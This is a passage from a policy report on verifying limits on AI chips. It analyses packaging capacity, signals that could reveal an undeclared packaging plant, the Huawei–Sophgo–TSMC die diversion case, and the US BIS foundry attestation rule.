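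Chipmakers can also connect HBM without TSMC's process. Intel's EMIB replaces the full interposer with small silicon bridges set into the substrate, and TrendForce (2026) reports that it is becoming more popular as customers look for alternatives to CoWoS. Powertech, a Taiwanese packaging firm, has developed a rival to one version of CoWoS and won large orders from American designers, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Crunch Reportedly Pushes U.S. AI Chipmakers to Powertech*. These methods are still difficult, but each increases the number of engineers who know how to put HBM next to a processor.

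### How concentrated packaging is in late 2026

Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence in monitoring depends on packaging staying concentrated. They think that no alternative matches TSMC's CoWoS in scale or yield, and that the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years.

Patel and colleagues describe a less concentrated industry. They report that JCET and another Chinese packaging firm, Tongfu, are racing to build capacity for critical steps in making HBM: forming the vertical connections through memory dies and stacking the dies. They warn that controls aimed at one company will fail if that company can outsource the work to others. Their account weakens the claim that only three firms can supply HBM, but it isn't direct evidence that JCET or Tongfu can join HBM to a logic die at scale.

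Evidence on that step comes from recent reports about packaging capacity. The figures below are estimates from investors and the trade press, and they count interposer wafers.

| Packaging capacity | Wafers a month | When |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | About 70,000 | 2025 |
| TSMC | 120,000–140,000 | 2026, projected |
| TSMC's packaging partners | 50,000–60,000 of new capacity | 2026, projected |
| TSMC | At least 200,000 | 2027, projected |
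| Chinese firms | No published figure found | |

The 2025 figure comes from TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026). The 2026 projections come from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), and the 2027 projection comes from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

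TSMC still dominates, but its partners would have between a quarter and a third of the combined capacity for 2026. In August 2026, TrendForce reported that TSMC had decided to have ASE and others, which already handled the mounting on substrates, also do much more of the harder work of joining dies to interposers. Some chip designers want TSMC to ship finished wafers directly to ASE or its subsidiary SPIL, which would do all the packaging.

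This change lets inspectors compare two companies' records again if ASE receives wafers from TSMC. But it also makes their work harder, because more companies will have the machines and staff to package an accelerator, and some of those staff will change jobs.

SJ Semiconductor had about 85% of China's market for 2.5D packaging, which includes methods like CoWoS that place dies side by side on an interposer, and about 8% of the world market in 2024, according to TrendForce. The Chinese market is highly concentrated, but that is changing. TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026) counted nearly ten large projects announced between May and July 2026, worth almost 40 billion yuan in total, though some are for car chips or memory. Li (2026) reports in *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* that by September,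 20 Chinese packaging firms, including specialist firms and start-ups, were moving into advanced packaging.

Many of these plants will not add significant capacity for years. In June 2026, JCET announced a 7.8-billion-yuan plant in Shanghai for products including AI servers and high-end graphics processors, and it expects the first phase to start production in the second half of 2028. SJ Semiconductor has begun building a 10-billion-yuan plant in the same part of the city (Li, 2026, *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project*).

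Koopmanschap and Barten are therefore right about where most frontier chips are packaged today, and this concentration makes it practical to monitor nearly all of the legal output. They expect the supply chain to stay concentrated, but that looks doubtful for packaging. An inspectorate could handle twenty more plants if their government declared them. However, the additional plants would make a hidden one harder to detect, because orders for bonders and job advertisements for packaging engineers would be routine in many more places.

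### What could reveal an undeclared plant

**Equipment orders** could give the earliest warning. Chen reports that packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, and in October 2026 Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put the wait at up to eight months. Suppliers know who has machines on order. The trade press learned that ASE and others wanted dicing and bonding machines for their new lines while the companies were still negotiating with South Korean suppliers. An inspectorate with access to the suppliers' order books would learn more than the press did, and learn it earlier.

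But a hidden plant may need only one or two bonders, which it could buy second-hand or take from a declared plant that was replacing them. Patel and colleagues say that Chinese firms can make HBM with older bonders, which are slower but don't raise the cost much. Plants that package ordinary chips also buy many of the same machines. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment alongside chips to strengthen controls on fabs. A register of that equipment could also cover high-precision bonders, but it would need to include those already installed and record each resale.

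Sales of testers would be a weaker signal. A commercial plant needs them to test thousands of packages quickly, but a hidden plant could plug each package into a server board and see whether it worked.

HBM is harder to do without, and unusual sales can show up in company accounts. Patel and colleagues describe how CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with non-functional chips that contained HBM. Patel and colleagues believe the trade stopped after they exposed it, since the companies' revenue returned to normal. An inspectorate could look for similar jumps in the sales of small firms that buy HBM.

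This wouldn't work if the plant had a stockpile of HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024. The 40,000 stacks for a 10,000-H100 cluster would be 0.4% of that. Epoch AI expects Huawei to have used up its stockpile by the end of 2026, but a reserve this small could easily remain.

Substrate orders could also reveal an undeclared packaging plant, but perhaps not for much longer. NVIDIA is reportedly developing a method called CoWoP that would mount the module directly on a specialised circuit board, and TrendForce notes that it could eventually eliminate the substrate. Inspectors would then have to look at orders for those boards instead.

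**People** may know about the plant even if it buys nothing unusual. They might include its engineers and the technicians who install and repair its machines. According to Patel and colleagues, the Chinese memory maker CXMT hired engineers from its foreign rivals and learned parts of the process from its equipment suppliers. An inspectorate could ask equipment makers to report service calls to any address not on the list of declared plants. A plant that maintained its own machines would avoid this, but it would need more specialists, any of whom might reveal that it exists.

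Laboratories can do **teardowns**, opening a finished chip's package to identify who made the logic dies and memory, as they did with Huawei's 910C. They can also compare the interposer, solder joints and moulding with those from declared plants. Sometimes a photograph is enough for a first guess. Epoch AI inferred the 950PR's memory type partly from an image in which the memory seemed too far from the compute dies to be HBM. However, a teardown can't provide an early warning because the plant has already delivered its chips by then, and a laboratory may never get a chip if a government keeps them in a secret data centre.

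Looking for several signals at once makes detection more likely. If inspectors had a 40% chance of noticing each of four independent signals, they would have an 87% chance of noticing at least one. But the signals would not be independent in a country whose government could arrange for the machines, memory and staff. For example, Chinese companies such as Hwatsing and ACM Research Shanghai already make thinning, dicing and plating equipment, so a plant in China could obtain some of its machines without any foreign supplier knowing.

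### Packaging plants in countries outside the agreement

A packaging plant in a country that hasn't joined the agreement leaves a gap in the tracing even if everyone knows where the plant is. Suppose a declared foundry sends 1,000 wafers to such a plant. The foundry records the shipment, but the plant has no duty to report what it received, and inspectors can't visit its reject store. If 20,854 good packages came back, as in the dishonest version of the earlier example, inspectors couldn't tell whether the yield was slightly low or somebody had kept 896 good dies.

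The plant could also package wafers from a fab in its own country or another non-member. No member's records would include them at all.

An agreement's coverage can be unclear when a packaging plant and its owner are in different countries. The Chinese company Tongfu has packaging plants in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia, and has long worked with the American designer AMD. leonliao cites reports that a package with several 3-nanometre dies has passed validation at the Penang plant. If Malaysia joined an agreement and China didn't, inspectors could visit that plant but not Tongfu's offices or other sites in China. If China joined and Malaysia didn't, the Penang plant wouldn't be covered unless the agreement also required governments to declare their companies' plants abroad.

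Koopmanschap and Barten propose the simplest remedy, presuming that any transfer of chips or chipmaking equipment outside the agreement is forbidden. To guard against undeclared packaging, the ban would have to cover wafers, loose dies, HBM and bonders as well as finished chips. Koopmanschap and Barten would also halt production at any fab that inspectors can't track, but members can do that only on their own territory or with the host government's consent.

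A complete ban would disrupt legitimate trade if an important packaging country stayed out. Members could instead allow shipments on strict conditions, such as probing and dicing the wafers in a member country first and sending abroad only good dies with readable IDs. In the running example, 44,800 dies would leave, and all of them would have to come back, whether in packages, as failures or as fragments. The foreign plant could not hide good dies among wafer-probe rejects, because it would have none, and inspectors could do all their counting in the member country. They would still need to check the IDs to catch swaps. A packaging firm might also agree to inspections as a condition of getting the work, although its government would have to let the inspectors in.

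Over a longer period, members could build their own packaging plants. Judging by JCET's schedule in Shanghai, this would take about two years from announcement to first production, and the plant would then have to reach a good yield.

Cutting off supplies works best against a country that has packaging plants but no advanced fabs or HBM of its own, and it requires all the suppliers to act together. Patel and colleagues note that Japan and the Netherlands have often matched American equipment controls six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese firms time to stockpile machines. Members of an agreement would need to start their export bans on the same day, preferably without months of public warning.

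These remedies would do little about a non-member with a complete supply chain, such as China. Asia Times describes China's packaging industry as relatively immune to American technology controls because it is already large and sophisticated. HBM remains China's main bottleneck, but Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM could support about 240,000 of Huawei's accelerators in 2026, and expects production to grow quickly. With smuggled and stockpiled parts and simpler memory included, Huawei's output for the year would equal about 880,000 H100s. If China stayed outside an agreement, its openly operating plants would therefore matter far more than a hidden line making a few thousand packages.

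## The Huawei dies: a test of the method

Huawei's Ascend processors are the best-documented case of AI dies leaving a legitimate supply chain in large numbers. TSMC made the dies for another customer, but they ended up in products from Huawei, which TSMC was forbidden to supply. No agreement on AI chips was in force, so no inspector was tracking the dies. But there is enough public information to work out which records would have conflicted, and how early.

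### How the dies reached Huawei

TSMC made Huawei's original AI processor, the Ascend 910, until American export rules stopped it in September 2020. The rules apply to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan because the equipment there uses American technology, as TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei AI* explains. When the chip's successor, the 910B, appeared, some press reports named the Chinese foundry SMIC as its maker.

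Two unnamed sources later gave Reuters a different account. According to TechSpot's summary of the Reuters report, Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and Sophgo took it to TSMC. The US House Select Committee on China calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei and says Huawei obtained the dies in 2023 and 2024. The dies went to China unpackaged, and plants there joined them to HBM.

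TechInsights, an outside laboratory, exposed the scheme. In the autumn of 2024, it examined the processor on Huawei's Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card, according to Heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. The processor, a 910B, contained a TSMC die that matched the one TSMC was making for Sophgo. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo in October.

All three companies denied wrongdoing. Sophgo said it obeyed the law and had no business links with Huawei, and it sent TSMC a report of its internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm suspected acting as a Huawei*. The US government nevertheless put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025. Huawei denied ever bringing the 910B to market, which is hard to reconcile with the card TechInsights took apart. TSMC denied delivering anything to Huawei after September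 2020. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC says it told the American and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that one type of chip it made for a customer might have reached a restricted company.

TSMC could still face a large fine. In April 2025, Reuters' sources said it could be $1 billion or more (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). American rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. An earlier SemiAnalysis report on Huawei's CloudMatrix servers valued the wafers TSMC made for Sophgo at about $500 million, which would make the maximum fine roughly $1 billion.

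A fine of that size would be rare, although ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, agreed to pay the US Commerce Department $1 billion in 2018. BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 over sales to Huawei. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay just over $252 million, the most the law allowed, for sending SMIC chipmaking equipment worth about $126 million, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). TSMC says in its annual report for 2025 that it is still cooperating with the authorities, and lists a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding. In a letter written after May 2026, the House committee still described the $1 billion penalty as potential.

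### How many dies TSMC made

The published estimates grew quickly. At a Senate hearing in February 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the nominee to oversee BIS, responded to a report of hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Air Freight News' *Report of TSMC chips made for Huawei “a huge concern”, US Commerce*. In March, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cited government officials who put the number of dies at more than 2 million. By April, Reuters had reported nearly 3 million. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis counted more than 2.9 million in September.

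The number of wafers follows from the size of the die, which is about 665 mm²:

N ≈ π × 300² / (4 × 665) − π × 300 / √(2 × 665) ≈ 80

| Estimate | Dies | Wafers if every die worked | Wafers if 70% worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials cited by CSIS | More than 2 million | 25,000 | About 36,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | More than 2.9 million | About 36,000 | About 52,000 |

The price gives a rough test of these figures. If a 7-nanometre wafer cost about $10,000, then $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers with 4 million die sites. Getting 2.9 million working dies from them would require a yield of a little over 70%, which is plausible for a large die on a process TSMC had been running for years, while 2 million would mean a yield of only 50%. This is only weak evidence for the higher estimate, because SemiAnalysis is the source of both the $500 million and the 2.9 million.

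TSMC would have had little reason to notice an order of this size. It ships roughly 12 million wafers a year across all its processes, so 50,000 wafers over two years would be about one in 500.

Huawei's 910C, the model that followed the 910B, joins two of these dies in one package, so the 900,000-die gap between the two estimates would be enough for 450,000 processors. That uncertainty is too large for verifying a limit on AI chips, but TSMC's own shipping records would remove most of it in a day.

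### How long the die bank lasted

Huawei used the dies gradually. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If every processor other than the 910C had one die, Huawei needed between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies for the two years, some of which SMIC made.

A stockpile of 2.9 million TSMC dies would therefore have lasted beyond 2025 unless Huawei lost a great many in packaging. Patel and colleagues forecast that it would run out within nine months of September 2025, or by about June 2026. Huawei doesn't publish how many dies it holds.

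In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had opened several 910Cs and found TSMC dies in them, along with an older generation of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC replied that the dies appeared to be the type TechInsights had examined a year earlier, which TSMC no longer made. These findings are consistent with Huawei still using stockpiled dies, and nothing in the teardowns pointed to new deliveries.

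However, a teardown of a few processors can't show what share of Huawei's output used TSMC dies. Estimating that share would require a random sample, but a laboratory can usually open only the processors it manages to buy.

### The memory that went with the dies

Huawei could not use the dies without HBM, which it also stockpiled. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks that reached China, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at about eight stacks each. The 2.9 million TSMC dies would make at most 1.45 million 910Cs, so the two stockpiles were enough for similar numbers of chips. Because SMIC's dies also needed HBM, Patel and colleagues expected it to become the bottleneck.

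Most of this memory arrived legally. By their count, Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks directly, including 7 million between 2 December 2024, when the United States announced its HBM controls, and the deadline for full compliance on 31 December. Buyers had expected the controls for months because officials and the press had discussed them openly.

That leaves about 1.6 million stacks from all other suppliers and routes. SemiAnalysis's CloudMatrix report described one such route. CoAsia Electronics, which distributes Samsung's memory, sold HBM to Faraday, a Taiwanese chip-design company. Faraday had the HBM packaged with a cheap logic die and shipped the packages to China. The solder was weak and melted at a low temperature, so a buyer could easily remove the memory and reuse it.

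SemiAnalysis points to a jump in CoAsia's revenue after the controls took effect. Revenue can show that a company sold more, but not what its customers did with the goods or what either firm knew about it. SemiAnalysis thought that exporting the packages was technically allowed. The evidence that anyone recovered the memory is also indirect, so it is weaker than the evidence for the TSMC dies, which a laboratory has seen.

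### What each check would have shown

Suppose an agreement covering both Taiwan and China had been in force from the start of 2023, and that TSMC shipped 36,000 wafers at an even rate over the roughly 20 months before it stopped, or about 1,800 a month. The real timing isn't public, but these assumptions allow a rough estimate of how much each check could have prevented.

| Check | First warning | Die sites shipped by then |
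|---|---|---|
| Count of wafers at the fab gate | None | All 2.9 million |
| Check of the die's design | Before production | None |
| Receipt from a declared packaging firm | About a week after the first shipment | About 33,000 |
| Comparison of finished packages with their buyer | About three months after the first shipment | About 430,000 |
| HBM balance | Perhaps during 2024, and clearly by December | Most or all |
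| Teardown, as actually happened | October 2024 | Nearly all |

Counting wafers as they left the fab would have found nothing wrong, because the false statement was about whose chip it was, which a count cannot test. TSMC made the wafers, recorded them, invoiced a real customer and received payment. Its shipping list would also have matched Sophgo's purchase records if inspectors had compared them.

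#### Checking the design

The earliest opportunity for a check was before production, when Sophgo sent TSMC the layout. A useful check would have identified what kind of chip the layout described. Comparing finished wafers with the layout would not have helped, because TSMC made exactly what Sophgo ordered.

TSMC argues in its annual report for 2025 that this is difficult because export controls often depend on features or performance that a foundry may be unable to verify independently. The corresponding passage in the previous year's report did not include this argument. TSMC is under investigation and has an obvious interest in making the argument, but it is partly right. A processor's speed depends on its clock rate and on which blocks the designer leaves switched on, and the foundry receives the layout as unlabeled shapes.

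However, inspectors would not have needed to know how fast the chip ran. A 665 mm² die filled with repeated matrix circuits, with connections for HBM along its edges, is an AI processor at any likely clock rate. TechInsights can identify such features from a finished chip, and a foundry has the complete layout from the start. Few customers order dies this large, so a foundry could check them all by hand. American rules in force since November 2026 push foundries toward such checks. Morales (2026) reports in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules flag* that fabs may no longer rely on the customer's specifications to judge a design's performance.

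Recognising the die as an AI processor would have been enough for an agreement that tracks all AI chips. The design would have gone on the product list, and TSMC would have had to follow every wafer of it to a declared packaging plant. Enforcing an export ban aimed at Huawei would also have required knowing that the die was for Huawei, which the layout didn't show.

TSMC did have one clue to the real owner. It had made the original Ascend 910, and Reuters' sources said that Sophgo's chip closely resembled it. The two dies were far from identical, since the 910's main die was only about 456 mm², but designers often reuse blocks of circuitry from one generation to the next. Software that searched TSMC's archive for matching blocks might have connected the new order with Huawei before TSMC made any wafers. Other customers would object to a foundry comparing their designs, because they license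 many standard blocks from the same suppliers. Those shared blocks would also make matches common, so someone would have to pick out the matches that suggested a common owner.

#### Asking for a receipt

The next opportunity to detect a problem came when the first boxes left Taiwan. If a declared packaging firm had been required to confirm receipt of each box within a few days, TSMC would have known within about a week that something was wrong, because no confirmation would have arrived. At the assumed rate, it would have shipped about 420 wafers by then, with 33,000 die sites.

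If TSMC had kept shipping during a three-week investigation like the one described earlier, another 1,250 wafers would have left, carrying 100,000 die sites. The agreement would therefore need to require foundries to hold further shipments of a design until they have a receipt for the last one. This would be a small burden for a customer buying tens of thousands of wafers if the receipts came promptly.

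Sophgo could have avoided the alarm by naming a real packaging firm willing to sign. An honest firm would then have recorded wafers arriving in Sophgo's name and, about three months later, finished processors leaving for Huawei. The mismatch between the wafers' buyer and the processors' buyer would have exposed the scheme after about 5,400 wafers. If the firm had stored the wafers instead, inspectors would have seen a growing die bank and no sign of the product Sophgo was supposedly making.

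Inspectors could also have asked Sophgo to show them the product. A designer that orders millions of accelerator dies should be selling accelerators, or at least testing some. If Sophgo had shown them a different chip, comparing it with one of TSMC's dies would have revealed the difference.

All this depends on the packaging firm telling the truth. If it had falsified its receipts and sales, and the Chinese government had backed it, the records would have matched. Someone would then have had to visit the plant. A visit at almost any time in 2024 should have found either TSMC wafers in storage or Huawei processors on the line, unless the firm had moved the work to an undeclared site.

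#### Balancing the memory

HBM deliveries would have provided a later warning. Each TSMC die needs about four stacks. Excluding the 7 million stacks that arrived in December 2024, Samsung supplied about 4.4 million, enough for 1.1 million dies. SMIC was struggling to make Ascend dies in quantity at the time, so an inspectorate with Samsung's delivery lists could have asked which dies the memory was for.

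The answer would not have been obvious, because other Chinese designers also use HBM and a buyer could truthfully say that it was stocking up ahead of possible controls. But the 507,000 Ascends that Huawei shipped in 2024 would have used only 2 to 3 million stacks, and by the end of that year China had received most of the 13 million. No ordinary level of production could explain the surplus. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that much of the world's HBM supply was unaccounted for in the last quarter of 2024.

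By then TSMC had stopped making the dies, so an HBM balance could not have kept them out of China, but it could have kept many of them idle. When the 7 million stacks left Samsung in December, TechInsights had already found the TSMC die, and everyone involved knew that Huawei had a stock of dies waiting for memory. Seven million stacks are enough for 875,000 910Cs. If governments had stopped HBM shipments to Huawei's suppliers as soon as TSMC stopped shipping dies, they would have limited Huawei's output more than any later penalty could.

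The CoAsia–Faraday route, like the more recent smuggling scheme that used cheap processors, would have passed both an HBM balance and the American 1% rule, but a stricter rule would have caught it. Patel and colleagues describe the exported chips as non-functional, so inspectors would have treated them as rejects and kept them in the store. Retesting a few dozen of the packages before export would have shown that they did not work, or that they did too little to justify the price of HBM.

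That requires the agreement to cover every package containing HBM, whatever the logic die. A product list based only on logic dies would have exempted packages with Faraday's cheap die, and inspectors would never have examined them.

### What the method would still have missed

SMIC's dies are the largest omission. Neither TSMC's records nor a receipt for its wafers can show how many Ascend dies SMIC made. If China had joined the agreement, inspectors would have needed the same count at SMIC's fab gate as at TSMC's. Without China, they could only have estimated the number of dies from SMIC's capacity, and Patel and colleagues' figures show how uncertain such estimates are. They thought SMIC could make millions of Ascend dies a month from at most 20,000 wafers, but at 80 die sites per wafer, the maximum would be 1.6 million even if every die worked.

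The checks would also have missed products outside the agreement. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has had TSMC make a processor for its servers, on a more advanced process than the Ascend's, and that it gets networking chips from TSMC through shell companies. These are not AI accelerators, so an agreement limited to AI dies would not cover them. But every wafer that TSMC makes for Huawei in this way frees capacity at SMIC for AI dies, and an inspectorate that counted only accelerators would not know why SMIC's output had risen.

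Huawei could also have changed the design to avoid the list. Four dies of about 170 mm² each could hold the same circuits as one large die, and a foundry that examined only very large dies would be less likely to notice them. Splitting a processor this way makes it somewhat slower and harder to package, but other companies already build accelerators from several dies. A design check limited to large dies would therefore work best the first time, before designers adapt to it.

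Finally, if an agreement had started after October 2024, the dies would already have been in China. None of the checks could bring them back, so inspectors would have to rely on Huawei's opening declaration, which they could compare with TSMC's records. If Huawei declared that it had received 2 million dies and TSMC's records showed 2.9 million shipped, inspectors would know that the declaration left out 900,000.

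Huawei could hide part of the stock more subtly by admitting that it received every die but exaggerating how many it had used. It could report that a batch of 910Cs contained TSMC dies when it contained SMIC dies. Its records would then show no TSMC dies left, while several hundred thousand sat in an undeclared warehouse.

To test this, inspectors would need to know what was inside the processors Huawei had already sold. Opening 100 of them at random would give TSMC's share to within about 10 percentage points. Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2025 has 1.46 million dies, so the uncertainty would be nearly 150,000 dies, enough for almost 75,000 more 910Cs. Reading an ECID from every processor would be far more precise and destroy none of them, provided TSMC had written an ID into each die and kept the list.

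## The US rule that ties foundries to packaging firms

In January 2025 the United States responded to the Huawei case with a rule requiring foundries and packaging firms to treat every advanced logic chip as a controlled AI chip unless a trusted company, sometimes the packaging firm, vouches for it (BIS 2025). The rule applies to fabs in Taiwan and South Korea in the same way as the earlier ban on supplying Huawei. It creates the legal link between the wafer and the finished package that an inspectorate would need.

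### The presumption and three ways to overcome it

American controls apply to chips above certain levels of performance, which BIS scores with this formula:

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add operations the chip can theoretically do each second. The 2 is there because each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. The strictest category, 3A090.a, covers chips that score at least 4,800, as well as chips that score at least 1,600 and have at least 5.92 points per square millimetre of advanced logic. An H100 scores about 15,800.

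A foundry can't read this score off a wafer, and its customer may lie about it. Note 1 to 3A090.a therefore begins with a presumption. It applies to any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one, or with transistors that are not flat. A foundry or packaging firm that exports such a chip, or transfers it within a country, must presume that it belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. This catches a great many harmless chips, including phone processors, so the note provides three ways to overcome the presumption:

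1. An approved or authorized designer supplies a datasheet or other attestation showing that the chip's performance is below the thresholds.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo (which include China), and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. One of 24 approved packaging firms packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

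Packages without HBM get a higher limit of 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The note does not mention 2028, so on a literal reading the limit would drop back to 30 billion for that year. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprinted the note a month later to correct a different mistake but did not add a limit for 2028.

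BIS began with 33 approved designers, including NVIDIA, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Boeing. The list of approved packaging firms includes ASE, Amkor, Powertech and Sigurd, but also TSMC, Samsung and Intel, so the firm that attests may be the foundry itself.

Authorized designers are companies that BIS has not vetted but considers low-risk. Their headquarters must be in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, and they can't be located in an embargoed country or have an ultimate parent there. They also agree to give the foundry information, which the foundry passes on to BIS. Under the 2025 text, from 13 April 2026 they must also have applied for approved status, and their authorization ends 180 days after they apply.

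### Why the finished package matters

Before 2025, BIS advised foundries to be suspicious of orders for products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The agency then concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance thresholds, and that foundries had no guidance on those chips.

BIS also worried that a customer could order a die just below the limit and then, once the wafer left the foundry, pay a packaging firm to build it into a product above the limit. A foundry that does its own packaging has a different problem, because its contract may forbid it from studying the customer's design file. BIS accepts that performance can be hard to assess even with the file, and TSMC makes much the same point in its own defence.

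BIS therefore settled on two facts that companies can check. The foundry knows which process it used, and the transistor count is, in BIS's words, "verifiable through communication between foundry and OSAT". To estimate the count, a firm multiplies each die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds the results for all the advanced logic dies in the package. This tends to overestimate the count, so in close cases the firm may count the transistors from the layout instead.

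Suppose a customer orders 190 mm² dies on a process that fits 100 million transistors into each square millimetre, then has two of them packaged together.

| | One die | Two dies in one package |
|---|---|---|
| Area of advanced logic | 190 mm² | 380 mm² |
| Transistors | 19 billion | 38 billion |
| Performance score | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Score per mm² | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| In category 3A090.a? | No | Yes |

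The single die is outside the category because it scores less than 1,600. A foundry that saw only the die would have no cause for concern, and even the finished package is below the old warning level of 50 billion transistors. Under the 2025 rule, the packaging firm must add the transistor counts of the two dies, so it can't truthfully attest to fewer than 30 billion. Unless the foundry can overcome the presumption another way, it must treat the die as a controlled AI chip.

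Adding up the transistors on every die in a package also prevents companies from evading the rule by splitting a large processor into smaller dies. At roughly 90 million transistors per square millimetre, the 665 mm² die that TSMC made for Sophgo would have about 60 billion transistors, and four 170 mm² dies in one package would have about the same total.

The transistor count is only a rough proxy for performance, though. From 2029, the two-die package in the example would pass if it had no HBM, even though it would score 3,000. 3A090.a would still cover the chip, but a foundry with a valid attestation would have little reason to investigate further.

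Even a chip under the 30-billion-transistor limit could reach a performance score of 4,800. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so if performance rose in proportion to transistor count, an equally efficient chip would need only about 24 billion to reach that score. BIS considers it very unlikely that a chip below the limit is an advanced AI chip. That may be good enough for export control, where the main concern is large numbers of powerful accelerators. But about 45 packages with 29 billion transistors each could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s.

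Another weakness is that a foundry usually ships wafers before anyone packages them, so the attestation will often describe what the packaging firm expects to build. The 2025 rule doesn't require a second statement once the package exists. If a customer changed the order from one die per package to two, an honest packaging firm ought to notice, but the foundry wouldn't know unless someone told it.

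### The amendment of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is mainly about data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also changed the foundry rule so that, from 19 November 2026, designers in countries that need a licence to receive AI chips have fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

The Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that, under the amended Note 1, attestations by foundries and packaging firms can no longer overcome the presumption if the chip's designer is located in a country of concern, such as China or Russia, or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The same applies to designers located in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or with ultimate parents headquartered there, because BIS thinks these countries carry a higher than normal risk of diversion.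 These designers can overcome the presumption only if they are approved or authorized themselves.

According to 이, mainly small designers without approved status had relied on the packaging attestations. The amendment is meant to stop a scheme in which Chinese investors set up a front company in Southeast Asia, keep each chip's transistor count below the limit, and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make the chips.

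The amendment's effect on a designer depends on the older conditions. None of the five countries is in the groups whose designers can be authorized, and a company with a Chinese parent can't be approved.

| Designer | Can it attest for itself? | Could a foundry or packaging firm attest for it before the amendment? | And now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Dutch designer, Dutch-owned | For 180 days after applying, then only if approved | Yes | Yes |
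| Singaporean designer, locally owned | Only if approved | Yes | No |
| Singaporean designer, Chinese-owned | No | Yes | No |

An attestation is no longer enough if the designer is Chinese-owned, even for a 2-billion-transistor camera chip made on a 16-nanometre process. The measure is blunt, but it means the foundry does not have to trust a packaging firm's word about a risky customer.

However, the foundry now has to know who owns its customer. Sophgo was openly Chinese and would fail the ownership check. A better-disguised front company, with a nominal owner in a country not on the list, could still use an approved packaging firm, but it would have to keep its packages under the transistor limit or find a packaging firm willing to lie about the transistor count.

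### What companies report and what nobody counts

Actual accelerators mostly don't go through this process. An H100 can't overcome the presumption because it does fall under 3A090.a. When TSMC sends such dies to a packaging plant in another country, it can use a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. The 2025 rule limited this exception to chips from approved or authorized designers. The plant and any parent company must be outside the embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November amendment kept the exception.

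The attestations classify chips as controlled or uncontrolled, but they don't track the controlled ones through packaging. The rule provides only a quarterly report for tracking them.

Foundries file the report with BIS when they make controlled or presumed-controlled chips for authorized designers. It lists the designer's name and address, the product names and the quantity sold that quarter. BIS put this duty on the foundries because there are only a few of them, while there are many designers and packaging firms.

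Sales to approved designers don't have to be reported. The reports therefore omit most of the world's AI chips, because the few American companies that use most of TSMC's CoWoS capacity are on the approved list. BIS exempted them because it trusts them to describe their chips accurately. An inspectorate trying to find out how many chips exist would need these companies' figures most.

The rule also doesn't specify which quantity to report. If a foundry sells the 1,000 wafers of the running example to an authorized designer, it could report 1,000 wafers, 64,000 die sites or 44,800 working dies. The report is due 30 days after the end of the quarter, so BIS might not learn of a sale on 1 May until the end of August, long after a well-prepared thief could have used the wafers.

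Under the 2025 rule, packaging firms attest to a property of the chip but don't report quantities. The rule does not require anyone to compare the number of dies a foundry shipped with the number a packaging firm received, or with the number of packages the firm made. It has no provision for counting, keeping or destroying rejects.

If the managers in the running example took 896 good dies and recorded them as rejects, they would break American law as soon as they transferred the dies without a licence. But no report required by the rule would reveal the violation. The foundry would have shipped the wafers lawfully to a permitted plant. If the designer was approved, there would be no quarterly report, and if it was authorized, the report would correctly list what the foundry had sold.

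On the form they complete about each authorized designer, foundries must state whether the amount ordered is inconsistent with the designer's size. If it is, the foundry has to resolve the discrepancy before going ahead. This is the closest the rule comes to a check on quantity. It could expose a tiny front company ordering tens of thousands of wafers, but not a packaging plant that keeps 2% of a normal order.

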